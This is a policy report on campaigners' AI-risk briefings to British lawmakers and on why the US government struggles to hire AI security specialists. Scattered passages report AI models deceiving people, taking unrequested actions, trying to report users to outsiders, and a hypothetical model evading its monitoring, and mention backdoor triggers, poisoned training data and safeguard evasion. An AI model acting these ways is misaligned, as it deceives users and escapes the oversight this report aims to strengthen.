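The bias towards good news is the less certain of the two findings, because Hjort and colleagues tested for it among Brazilian mayors and did not find it. Both teams found that people pay too little attention to precision. Nakajima (2021) found a related weakness among education officials in American states and districts, who preferred large and local studies but did not prefer experiments to observational studies. Presentation can help a little, as participants in Vivalt and Coville's experiments responded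 better to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval.

This is a practical reason to have someone in the office who can say how far to trust a figure. This advice matters more for catastrophic risks than for school meals, because the estimates are much rougher. A busy minister may remember one forecaster's estimate of a 5% chance and forget that another competent forecaster said 0.1%.

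### ControlAI's briefings in Parliament

The study closest to AI in DellaVigna and colleagues' review is an experiment by Mehmood and colleagues (2022), who gave AI training to 301 deputy ministers in Pakistan. It measured the ministers' support for AI in policymaking, not how they would handle its dangers. The available figures on AI risk briefings come largely from campaigners.

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff write to lawmakers they have never met, explain why many experts fear human extinction, and ask them to support a public statement. The British version calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings she gave between September 2024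 and February 2026, all but 14 of them to parliamentarians in person. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

More than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement by February 2026, although staffers and MPs who saw it early on had told her that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. She writes that the first ten were the hardest to persuade, and that after 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began to introduce their colleagues.

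Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, reports that ControlAI briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries, and that about half of those briefed in Britain went on to support the campaign. He credits the work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives a more detailed assessment. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. They counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026 and a success rate of 48.5% in meetings with lawmakers who had not already signed. They also compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest and cheapest.

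This is impressive for about three full-time staff with no contacts in Parliament. It also shows that politicians from several parties will sign a statement about extinction. It is much harder to tell from such numbers whether the briefings have changed government policy, let alone made a catastrophe less likely.

Lawmakers who agree to meet strangers about AI are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. Hjort and colleagues avoided this bias by counting every mayor they invited, including the majority who did not attend. To do the same, ControlAI would have to compare the share of supporters among all the lawmakers it wrote to with the share in a similar group it had not contacted.

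Some supporters might have signed without a briefing. lgonza mentions more than 160 meetings, which at a success rate of 48.5% would account for about 78 of the 125 signatures. The remaining 47 or so presumably signed by email, after talking to a colleague, or before the meeting had really started. That may mean the message was spreading by itself, as García Martínez believes, or that many lawmakers needed no persuading.

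Signing is also a fairly small commitment. The statement asks the government to keep its own promise to regulate, and 32 of the supporters sit in devolved legislatures that cannot make law for the whole country. lgonza's comparison of campaigns suggests that the number of signatures is a poor predictor of results. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year and helped secure one. Zero Hour had 246 parliamentarians backing its climate bill after five and a half years and was still campaigning.

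Later events show how hard it is to assign credit. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Bills of this type very rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

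On 12 October, the minister for AI announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. The minister also told Parliament that the government would consider how its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). In March, Sobel had proposed an amendment to the bill, drafted with input from ControlAI, that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency.

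The briefings may well have contributed to the announcement, but other factors could also explain it. In the preceding weeks, AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute had disclosed that AI models were taking increasingly sophisticated actions nobody had asked for, including deception. The minister also had more than 100 technical specialists of his own at the institute. García Martínez herself names the harm from deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development as outside causes of the growing interest.

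Opinion moved quickly in Washington too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 Congress had three serious bills or drafts that would set up a federal regulator for frontier models. Almost any group that briefed American lawmakers on AI risk that year could have claimed this as a success.

A campaign could learn more with little extra effort by choosing at random which lawmakers to invite to briefings first, then comparing the speeches, questions and votes of the two groups. However, it could reliably detect only a large effect. Suppose it invited half of the 650 members of the House of Commons, and one member in ten would have asked a question about AI risk anyway. To have a good chance of detecting a difference, the campaign would need the invitations to raise that share by about 7 percentage points. If 40% of those invited attended,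 the briefings would have to raise the share by about 18 points among attendees. Supporters who talked to uninvited colleagues would help the campaign but shrink the measured difference further.

### From reminder letters to catastrophic risks

Reminder letters are among the easiest evidence-based policies to adopt, because they are cheap, few people oppose them, and several good trials had already shown that they work. A session on these letters raised adoption by 10 percentage points among those who attended, and cities drop most of the improvements they have tested themselves. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a smaller effect from a briefing on how to license AI developers.

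However, many officials start out knowing very little about catastrophic risks, so a first briefing may change their beliefs much more than another study of tax letters would. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that AI systems deceive people without any engineer having programmed them to do it. But unlike a Brazilian mayor, a backbench MP cannot change policy alone.

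The trials also compared officials' beliefs with a known answer. Hjort and colleagues told mayors that reminders raised tax revenue by about 12%, and could then check whether the mayors' beliefs had moved closer to that figure. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much a licensing system would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, and competent people disagree about whether it would help at all. A trial of AI briefings could therefore show that officials had changed their minds without showing that they were better informed.

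Experience would also be slow to correct mistaken beliefs, or to remove doubts about measures that work. A city that sends a new letter about unpaid fines can count the payments within three months. But an official who helps prevent a pandemic sees an ordinary year, and can't tell whether the measure worked or no pandemic was coming.

The finding about inertia probably carries over best, because it depends little on the letters' subject. New requirements are more likely to last if they change something that officials already do and have money for. This favours Sobel's amendment to a government bill over his separate bill, and supports Crowley and colleagues' habit of first asking what an office is working on. But advocates may choose measures because they are easy to add to existing work, even when the risk calls for a new institution.

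The trials provide the least evidence about how officials respond when they also hear opposing arguments. At the mayors' convention, for example, no one argued against reminder letters. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. These counts measure influence no better than ControlAI's own, since ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies. But they mean that an official who hears a briefing on AI risk will probably also hear the companies' case, perhaps more often. An experiment in which officials heard both would be closer to the conditions in which they decide.

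## Which expertise governments lack, and why it is hard to hire

Officials who hear AI companies' arguments more often than anyone else's need a colleague who can check them. In the United States, the country researchers have studied most closely, few offices have one. "AI expertise" covers many skills, so an agency can have plenty of one and none of another.

### Eight kinds of AI security specialist

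In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, identified eight groups of people the US government would need in an AI emergency and where they currently work.

| Group | What its members can do in an emergency |
|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Work out why a model behaves as it does and how to contain it |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test what a model can do, attack it to find weaknesses, and trace harmful output to its cause |
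| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Find out whether several AI systems are colluding or setting each other off |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Watch the computers that run a model, and roll it back or shut it down |
| Adversarial defence | Remove hidden triggers from a model and protect its weights (the numbers that make it up) |
| Application security | Stop users from talking a model out of its safeguards |
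| Data integrity and forensics | Find poisoned or secret material in training data and trace its origin |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check a model's security measures against official standards |

An appendix adds a ninth group, security engineers, who protect data centres and stored weights. The boundaries between groups are somewhat arbitrary, but LawAI's scenarios show that different incidents require different specialists. If hackers stole a model that was good at biological design and put it online, the government would mainly need evaluators and adversarial defence specialists. If a foreign state had hidden a trigger in the AI system that defends the power grid, the government would need people from six of the eight groups.

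People who are expert in both AI and a second field are even scarcer. LawAI's interviewees said that people with world-class knowledge of both fields are exceedingly rare and often essential. US agencies, for example, have many good cyber defenders but few people who can manage a project that involves both AI and cyber defence. One interviewee said that people who know both AI and biology keep leaving government, though some remain at NIST and in the national laboratories. A team of single-field experts is an imperfect substitute because its members first have to learn each other's technical language, which usually takes longer than a crisis lasts.

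Knowledge of one field can mislead, as an example from virology shows. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Most expert virologists surveyed expected no AI model to beat a top team before 2030. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of experts. The virologists understood the laboratory work but misjudged the pace of AI. An AI researcher could easily make the opposite mistake and take a high score on a written test for the ability to make a weapon.

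Governments also need lawyers who understand AI, though LawAI's typology omits them because it covers only technical responders. Governments need someone who can both notice that a threshold in "operations per second" would cover nobody and judge how a court would read the corrected version.

### How reliable the evidence of a shortage is

Nobody has counted the missing specialists directly. LawAI relied mainly on public documents and interviews with current and former officials and outside experts. Interviews reveal things that no database records, such as which teams are overstretched. But they reach only officials willing to talk, and people in a small office have a reason to say it is too small. Secrecy also hides staffing at whole agencies, including the National Security Agency, which may employ many AI specialists.

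Job codes, which record the occupation attached to each post, are an unreliable way to count AI staff, although they look more objective. A "computer scientist" may study neural networks or maintain a payroll system. LawAI cites a 2023 finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that the Department of Defense had significant problems identifying its AI workforce. An earlier study had found AI talent in the department that managers struggled to locate and use. Job codes can therefore exaggerate a shortage, because some of the people who appear to be missing already work there in other jobs.

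Headcounts don't measure skill. CAISSI, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had just over 20 staff when LawAI wrote. The Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people into an "AI Corps" in 2024, and some soon resigned. Neither figure shows how many people the work requires or how many staff have a security clearance.

The think tanks that describe the shortage in most detail also want the government to spend more on fixing it, so their claims call for some caution. But they come from different political camps. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (America First Policy Institute, March 2026) praises President Trump's AI policy and still concludes that the government cannot attract high-quality AI talent. Congress has little data of its own. Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation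 in Federal Agencies* (2026) complains that agencies don't tell Congress enough about their hiring problems and talent gaps. It seems safe to conclude that there is a shortage, but not to estimate its size.

### What the companies know

Government laboratories led the development of nuclear technology, so the state employed the people who understood it. Egan and her co-authors call the situation in AI "a public problem in private hands", because private companies lead the development and the company that built a model understands best what it can do and where it is weak.

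As of November 2025, the US government learned about new models largely because companies chose to tell it. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 that gave the government's testers access to models before release. Google and xAI did not mention sharing information with the government in the documents they published with their latest models. Egan and colleagues also point out that openness can harm a company. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that one of its models sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to outsiders, although later tests found similar behaviour in competitors' models. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on chemical, biological and nuclear tests, because the results might expose the developer to liability or regulation.

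The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, says that as a result, policymakers get infrequent briefings that tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Some important questions, such as whether AI systems already running on classified networks have exploitable flaws, go unanswered because nobody has the resources to answer them. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with much greater ability to carry out cyberattacks. Weeks later, the agency that defends US infrastructure against such attacks still had no access to it.

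Officials also know secrets about nuclear and biological weapons that they cannot share with companies, which is why Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration since early 2024 to assess its models. So even a law that forced companies to disclose everything would solve only part of the problem. Officials would also need enough expertise to notice when a test is missing from several hundred pages of results.

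### Pay ceilings

Most US civil servants are on a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. The law adds a supplement for local costs but caps the total at the salary of a certain rank of senior official. Because of this cap, the top three steps of grade 15 all pay $197,200 on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's scale for Dallas (*General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*). According to a Federal Register notice, special senior-level and scientific posts can pay up to $228,000, or $209,600 in agencies without a certified appraisal system.

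AI companies pay far more than governments do. The best-paid AI evaluation post in NIST's 2025 budget request was listed at $164,000, while a post on OpenAI's evaluation team was listed at $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares (Egan et al.). Salvador et al. put median pay for software engineers in the industry above $500,000, and LawAI notes that top researchers can earn seven or eight figures. People who can test a frontier model can usually also help train one, so the government has to compete with the pay for that more profitable work.

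These comparisons apply less to people outside the big companies. Start-ups, universities and non-profits generally pay lower salaries, and a federal salary would be a raise for many doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

### Procedure and security clearances

Ordinary federal hiring requires a public advertisement and a formal ranking of candidates. Congress and past administrations introduced such rules to prevent favouritism, but the rules make hiring slow. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, reports an average of 101 days per hire in the 2024 fiscal year in its *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* and sets a target of 80 days. GAO took about 103 days to fill its own most important types of post. Agencies can use special hiring authorities to skip some steps, but LawAI found that hiring this way still routinely takes three to six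 months.

Clearances take longer because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, neighbours, employers and friends, and there are too few investigators. A Secret clearance takes several months on average. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months, often a year or more, and costs the agency over $5,000. A specialist who already has a clearance may still wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept it.

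Agencies also apply the standards differently. Some tolerate almost no past drug use, while others overlook it after a few years. LawAI worries that this puts off candidates from Silicon Valley in particular. An interim clearance can save several months, though some agencies attach so many restrictions to it that the new employee can do little useful work.

### Citizenship and company shares

With limited exceptions, only US citizens can get a security clearance. According to LawAI, most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI training were born abroad. Many immigrants become citizens, but the rule still excludes a significant share of the best candidates from classified work. Relaxing the rule would carry a real risk of espionage.

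AI companies also pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or rights to future shares, which creates conflicts of interest. For example, an evaluator who holds $1 million of shares in a company might lose a large part of that money by warning that its new model is too dangerous to release, and might gain from a favourable report. Conflict-of-interest rules therefore generally require officials to stay out of such decisions or sell the shares.

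Keeping an AI specialist out of decisions that affect companies whose shares they own defeats the purpose of hiring them, because almost every important decision affects a few large companies. Selling the shares may mean giving up years of expected gains, which few people will do for a six-month job. Agencies can grant waivers or keep the person away from particular information, but only case by case. The rules are lighter for people who serve a limited number of days a year, and they mostly don't apply to contractors. It seems hard to justify banning employees from owning shares that contractors working alongside them may keep.

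### Managers who cannot judge the candidates

Even when a good candidate accepts the pay and the wait, the agency still has to recognise that they are good. Federal agencies have often relied on questionnaires in which applicants rate their own skills, which favours confident people over competent ones. OPM's figures suggest that only about 20% of positions used competency-based assessments in the 2024 fiscal year.

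Recruiters who know little about AI tend to rely on degrees and long CVs, which works badly in a field where some respected independent researchers have only a bachelor's degree. The Partnership for Public Service adds that agencies often lack money for technical tests, and that the pay and classification system was designed in the 1940s with clerical work in mind.

The government has started to change this. *Merit Hiring Fact Sheet* (2025) tells agencies to stop using self-assessments, and OPM wants every position to have a competency-based test by the 2027 fiscal year. According to OPM's *FY 2026 Annual Evaluation Plan*, subject experts must now judge CVs and interviews. The reform is sensible, but an agency with no AI experts has nobody to assess AI candidates, so the agencies with the worst shortages will find it hardest to follow. It is also too early to know whether the reform works.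 The 2026 fiscal year was the first under the new system, and OPM planned only descriptive studies of it.

Choosing between applicants may be harder than finding them. In December 2025 the government announced Tech Force, a programme of short technical placements, and more than 35,000 people expressed interest within a month.

### A researcher who applies in January 2026

A hypothetical AI security researcher, a US citizen with no clearance, applies on 12 January 2026 for an agency job that requires Top Secret access. If the agency takes the average 101 days, she gets an offer on 23 April. She hands in her clearance forms ten days later, and the investigation takes a year. The agency then takes three weeks to give her a badge, a computer and access to its systems. She starts on 24 May 2027, 497 days after she applied.

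An agency that needs staff sooner would gain most by fixing the clearance delay. Meeting OPM's 80-day hiring target would have let her start only 21 days sooner. With a six-month clearance, she would have started by late November 2026. If the agency had let her begin with unclassified work, she could have started in mid-May 2026. (Official hiring averages may already include some of the final paperwork, in which case these dates are a few weeks too late.)

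AI can change a lot in sixteen months. Egan and her co-authors note that the length of the software tasks models could complete nearly tripled in 180 days of 2025.

Her pay might compare as follows. The company salary is the midpoint of OpenAI's advertised range, and the value of the shares is an assumption.

| | Agency | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $197,200 | $285,000 |
| Bonus of 25% | $49,300 | none assumed |
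| Shares vesting each year | none | $200,000 |
| Total per year | $246,500 | $485,000 |

She would earn about half as much in government, giving up $477,000 over two years. The agency could offer a 50% bonus with OPM's approval, but a separate ceiling on total pay, $253,100 in 2026, would limit the bonus to $6,600. OPM can lift that ceiling for a few critical posts. Many agencies would start her on a lower step and offer no bonus.

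### Expertise lost in 2025 and 2026

While agencies struggled to hire, they also lost many of the specialists they had. The losses went well beyond NIST's cryptographers and their colleagues.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect power grids, water systems and other essential services from attack. Starks (2026) reports in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* that about 1,000 of its workers, roughly a third of the agency, have left. McKay (2026) reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that the agency has also cut back its help to the companies and utilities that run critical infrastructure. CISA is also not on the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators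 without CISA.

CISA's loss of a third of its staff may have removed more or less than a third of its expertise. People with good outside offers often leave first, which would make the loss of expertise larger, but some of the lost posts may have been administrative. Geller (2026) reports in *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts* that five members of the House homeland security committee asked GAO in August 2026 to study the cuts because they thought Congress had too little information about them. In September, three senior House Democrats introduced a bill that would require CISA to assess what its workforce can still do.

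In February 2025 the US government dismissed up to 350 employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear arsenal, the Associated Press reported. They included people who worked on reassembling warheads. By the Associated Press's account, the government withdrew all but 28 of the dismissals about a day later, and the agency recovered most of its expertise only because someone quickly noticed what the dismissed employees did. The Department of Energy said that fewer than 50 people had been dismissed and that their posts were mainly administrative.

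Congress created a White House pandemic office in 2022, and it had around 20 staff under President Biden. By mid-2025, press reports described it as nearly empty, although the law still required it to exist. The White House's senior biosecurity official, Gerald Parker, resigned that July.

Nearly every member of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, a team that built urgent technical fixes, resigned in April 2025. Rebuilding such a team means recruiting under the same pay limits, procedures and clearance requirements, from candidates who have seen what happened to their predecessors.

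### Contractors, companies, AI tools and generalists

Governments may not need many specialists of their own. LawAI partly agrees, saying that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive and that people working at the frontier have the most current knowledge.

The point about cost is weak. IFP estimates that an employee costs the government about 1.8 times their salary. At that rate, 300 specialists on $500,000 each would cost $270 million a year, or about 0.004% of federal spending. Legal pay ceilings are a much bigger obstacle than the cost. The point about current knowledge is stronger, since someone who leaves an AI company starts to fall behind within months. That is a reason for specialists to move regularly in and out of government rather than spend their whole careers there.

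Contractors can do much of the work. Federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE already have many staff with clearances, and LawAI considers them the most accessible source of help in the near term. But under US rules, only officials can make decisions on the government's behalf. Official guidance also says that an agency needs enough expertise of its own to evaluate a contractor's work and come up with alternatives. An agency without that expertise in effect leaves the decision to the contractor. Egan and her co-authors argue that outside help cannot replace internal experts because so much of the material is classified, but this is not very convincing for research centres whose staff have clearances. A better reason may be that an agency can fail to act on correct outside advice, as NIST did in the Dual EC affair.

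AI companies know their own models best, so an agency should consult them in an emergency. But the companies would have reasons to play down their liability and protect their reputations, so someone else would have to check what they said.

AI tools are the most serious alternative. In August 2025 the federal chief information officer told Nextgov that the administration hoped AI could make up for some of its staffing losses. That idea looks better now, because models can explain a technical paper to an official in minutes and do a lot of the analysis that used to take a specialist days. A small team can probably do far more work as a result. But the companies that make the best models are the ones the government most needs to check, and an agency that asked Claude whether Anthropic's safety tests were adequate would have reason to worry that the answer was biased. It could ask a competitor's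 model as well, but would then need someone to judge between the answers. The agency also needs access to the tools, which CISA lacked when Claude Mythos came out.

Others hold that good judgement matters more than technical knowledge, and they are partly right. Vivalt and Coville found that researchers were not noticeably less biased than officials in how they read new evidence, and the virologists' forecasts were badly wrong about AI in their own field. Specialists may also know little about budgets, law or what a minister can persuade colleagues to accept. But people can only judge what they notice, and an experienced generalist could read a draft rule carefully without seeing that it left out the most capable model.

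No trial seems to have compared offices run by specialists with offices run by generalists. Most agencies will need both kinds of staff, in proportions that probably depend on the task. Specialists are needed to test AI models, but the office that does the testing needs a manager who knows how the government works. LawAI's interviewees doubted that people brought in for a short time could manage such an office well. For management posts, an agency may do better to teach its existing managers about AI than to search for a researcher who can also manage.

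## Routes into government for specialists

An agency that cannot wait sixteen months for a specialist needs an exception to ordinary federal hiring. Each exception rests on a hiring authority, a legal rule that lets an agency recruit a certain kind of person through a set procedure. These exceptions shorten recruitment but not the wait for a security clearance, and each excludes some people the government would like to hire.

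### The legal routes in the United States

LawAI compared the hiring authorities an agency could use in an AI emergency and found that the three most promising were the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), expert and consultant appointments, and a set of rules called Schedule A. Agencies can also buy a specialist's time through a contract.

| Route | Who is eligible | Who pays | Usual time | Main limit |
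|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA assignment | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | The agency, the home organisation or both | 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone with the expertise | The agency, unless the expert waives pay | Varies by agency | May not do the work of regular staff |
| Schedule A | Depends on the clause, but often includes company staff | The agency | Weeks to months | The quickest clause allows only 60 days a year |
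| Contract | Companies, research centres and individuals | The agency | Weeks under an existing contract, up to two years for a new one | May not take decisions for the government |

The IPA works by secondment, which means a person works temporarily in one organisation while still employed by another. The person must have worked for their home organisation for at least 90 days. The agency and the home organisation negotiate who pays. If a university agrees to keep paying the salary, the agency gets an expert for free, and a foundation can cover the university's costs. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it once for up to two more.

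Companies cannot lend staff under the IPA, even if they are public benefit corporations like Anthropic, and independent researchers have no employer to lend them. A non-profit new to the scheme needs a certificate from an agency, which it cannot get until it has a particular person to send. Lawyers on both sides then review the agreement. Either side can end the assignment at any time, so a university could recall its researcher in the middle of a crisis, when its own need for AI experts would be greatest.

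Expert and consultant appointments are open to people from any employer. Someone who works only when needed can stay indefinitely, and someone who waives government pay can keep a company salary. But the rules bar experts from doing the work of regular employees or filling in during staff shortages. An agency with no AI evaluators could probably appoint one this way, but an agency with three overworked evaluators might not be able to add a fourth.

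Agencies seem to have used the authority sparingly. The Federal Trade Commission had two unpaid experts in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years and nine in 2021. Its inspector general found that the agency had no documented process for finding them.

Schedule A lists types of job that agencies can fill without the usual examination of candidates. One clause covers any "critical hiring need" for 30 days, which can be extended once by another 30. Another lets agencies employ university teachers for up to 130 working days a year, and a third covers fellowships and exchanges with industry for up to four years. OPM can add clauses without asking Congress, which makes Schedule A the easiest of the three authorities to adapt to AI. However, it has no provision for sharing the cost, so the agency pays the whole salary.

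An agency can make any of these people a special government employee if it expects them to serve no more than 130 days in a year. This legal status relaxes some ethics rules, and the person can keep collecting a salary from an outside employer for the days they spend in government. It is still a crime for them to take a substantial part in a matter that directly affects their own finances or their employer's. If they unexpectedly serve longer than 130 days, they keep the status for the rest of the year.

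Bringing in specialists under contract avoids most of the ethics rules, but a new contract takes a long time to arrange. Some agencies therefore sign standing contracts in advance and place orders under them when a need arises, as the Federal Emergency Management Agency does for disasters. LawAI's interviewees expected such an order to take a few weeks, or two months at most. A few departments can also use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from much of procurement law and which the government relied on for COVID-19 vaccines. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, lacks this authority. Congress also intended these agreements for research and prototypes, so an agency could not easily use one just to bring in people.

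Suppose the AI testing centre wants three people for four months, or about 85 working days, to study a model that has started to evade its monitoring. One works for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, one is an engineer at Google, and one is an independent researcher.

The METR evaluator can come under the IPA on her existing salary. The Google engineer can come as an unpaid expert and stay on Google's payroll. But he cannot work on a Google model, and the agency's lawyers may object to his working on a competitor's, because a finding against a competitor could benefit Google. The independent researcher has no other salary, so the centre would have to pay her as an expert, at an annual rate of up to about $163,000 on the 2025 scale. Appointments under the "critical hiring need" clause might bring the engineer and the researcher in sooner, but would expire before the job was finished.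 All three would need clearances if the work was classified.

### The Tech Force

The largest current scheme is the US Tech Force, which brings early-career technologists into agencies for two years. The Office of Personnel Management advertises the posts and reviews the applications, and agencies then choose from the pool and pay the salaries. Salvador and colleagues describe a plan for teams of 30 to 40 people at most large agencies, under managers from the private sector.

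Tech Force launched in December 2025, aiming to hire 1,000 people in its first cohort. By May 2026 it had hired about 200, of whom 10 had started work. About 60 were at work in June and about 500 in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is about 1.4% of the 35,000 people who had expressed interest in the first month, so the scheme is not short of applicants.

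Officials have given some reasons for the delay. The Energy Department's chief information officer said that it still takes a long time for new employees to start after being selected. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security programme for cloud services, wrote in a post that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave afterwards. OPM says it will reach its goal.

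The count of 500 covers every kind of technical work, so it includes engineers who repair benefits websites as well as anyone who tests AI models. The scheme has since begun recruiting for single departments, including a "War Force" for the Pentagon. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) describes War Force as part of the larger programme.

Salvador and colleagues want Congress to provide $50 million so that the Office of Personnel Management can cover a third of each salary. This implies total salaries of $150 million a year, or an average of $150,000 for 1,000 people. A more basic weakness is that everyone's term ends after two years, when they have just learned how their agency works. A House bill of November 2026 would give them a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

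### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to organise a pool of outside AI experts for emergencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The memorandum set no budget and did not specify who would choose the members or on what terms they would serve.

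Small Wars Journal (2026) called the concept novel and untested, and expected problems with security clearances, intellectual property and competition from private-sector salaries. The idea dates back to at least 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended a civilian digital reserve. Bills to create one did not pass.

On 1 December 2026 OPM published a draft recruitment website for the reserve by mistake and soon took it down. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) summarises a report on it by The Washington Sun. Volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would have to be US citizens with security clearances, and would probably become special government employees. Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive had used that status, which had drawn heavy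 ethics scrutiny. Volunteers would never advise on matters connected with their employers.

If the final rules look like the draft, the reserve will be quick to call up but will probably miss many of the people it most needs. Requiring members to already hold a clearance avoids the longest delay, but it excludes everyone without one, which must include much of the staff of AI companies. Because a few companies make the leading models, the employees who best understand a failing model would also have to stand aside. They could still help on their employer's behalf, and the reserve could supply people to check what the employer said.

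LawAI had proposed a more expensive version, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists and regular joint exercises. Salvador and colleagues suggested a $100 million pilot at the Pentagon to cover pay and clearances. Paying for clearances in advance seems the most valuable part of either proposal, because a reserve could then recruit people for their knowledge of AI rather than their employment history. Wolfram also reports that Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists thinks outside advisers alone would be only a "band aid". Her objection is hard to answer while agencies are losing the permanent staff who would have to tell the reservists where to look.

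### Policy fellowships

A policy fellowship is a fixed-term placement in a public body, often paid for by an outside organisation. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run the best-known one for scientists since 1973. Fellows normally need a doctorate and serve for a year at first. The programme has more than 4,000 alumni, most of whom worked in executive agencies. TechCongress has placed technologists with members and committees of Congress since 2016.

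The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, focuses on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. It places fellows in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years and pays them itself, so hosts get a specialist without using their own hiring budgets. Opportunity Desk, a website that lists fellowships, lists base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for mid-level fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Including allowances for benefits, training and relocation, a mid-level fellow costs Horizon up to $153,000 in the first year.

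Getting into government through the standard fellowship is no faster than getting a federal job. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives a timetable in which people who applied in the summer of 2026 train part-time from January to March 2027 and are matched and placed by that summer. The training covers how the government works, which a new civil servant often has to learn on the job.

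In June 2026 Horizon added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced people in executive branch offices as soon as possible. Applications closed on 22 July. Horizon explained the urgency in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for potential recruits. The Treasury, which had done very little on AI policy six months earlier, now had to run a clearing house for software weaknesses that AI finds. The White House cyber office had a few dozen staff and had just lost some of those who worked on AI. It is too early to say whether the new fellowship fills such gaps faster than the older one.

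Little information is available on what fellows do after their fellowships. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that Horizon has placed more than 150people and that over 90% of them went on to full-time work in policy or government. A wiki is a weak source for such figures, and in mid-2025 Horizon itself described a community of just over 85 fellows and alumni. AAAS has said that around half of its fellows stay in policy.

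The difference between 90% and half may have little to do with the quality of the two schemes. Many AAAS fellows have academic careers to return to, while people who apply to Horizon often want to move into policy for good, and some would have done so without a fellowship. To measure what Horizon adds, someone would have to follow the applicants it narrowly rejected and see how many found policy jobs anyway.

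### Routes in Britain

The British civil service must also normally recruit by open competition, but its rules allow temporary appointments and secondments of up to two years without one. Unlike the IPA, the secondment rule does not exclude companies. A British department can therefore borrow an engineer from an AI company fairly directly, but must handle the conflict of interest through the terms of the secondment.

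Britain also spends public money on fellowships like those that American philanthropists fund. UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, pays academics to work on policy questions in government departments. Research councils fund doctoral students to spend about three months in Parliament's science office.

In 2025 the British government announced a fellowship to bring AI engineers into departments, funded by a $1 million grant from Meta to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. The engineers were to build tools with open models, the kind Meta released.

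### Contributions that need no change of job

Many specialists will never want a government post, but some can help without one. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, it must normally publish a draft and accept comments from anyone, as the Commerce Department did with its proposal to require reports on AI training runs. The agency must then respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignores them. If a two-page comment proves that a draft threshold would cover nobody, the agency will find it hard to dismiss, regardless of who sent it.

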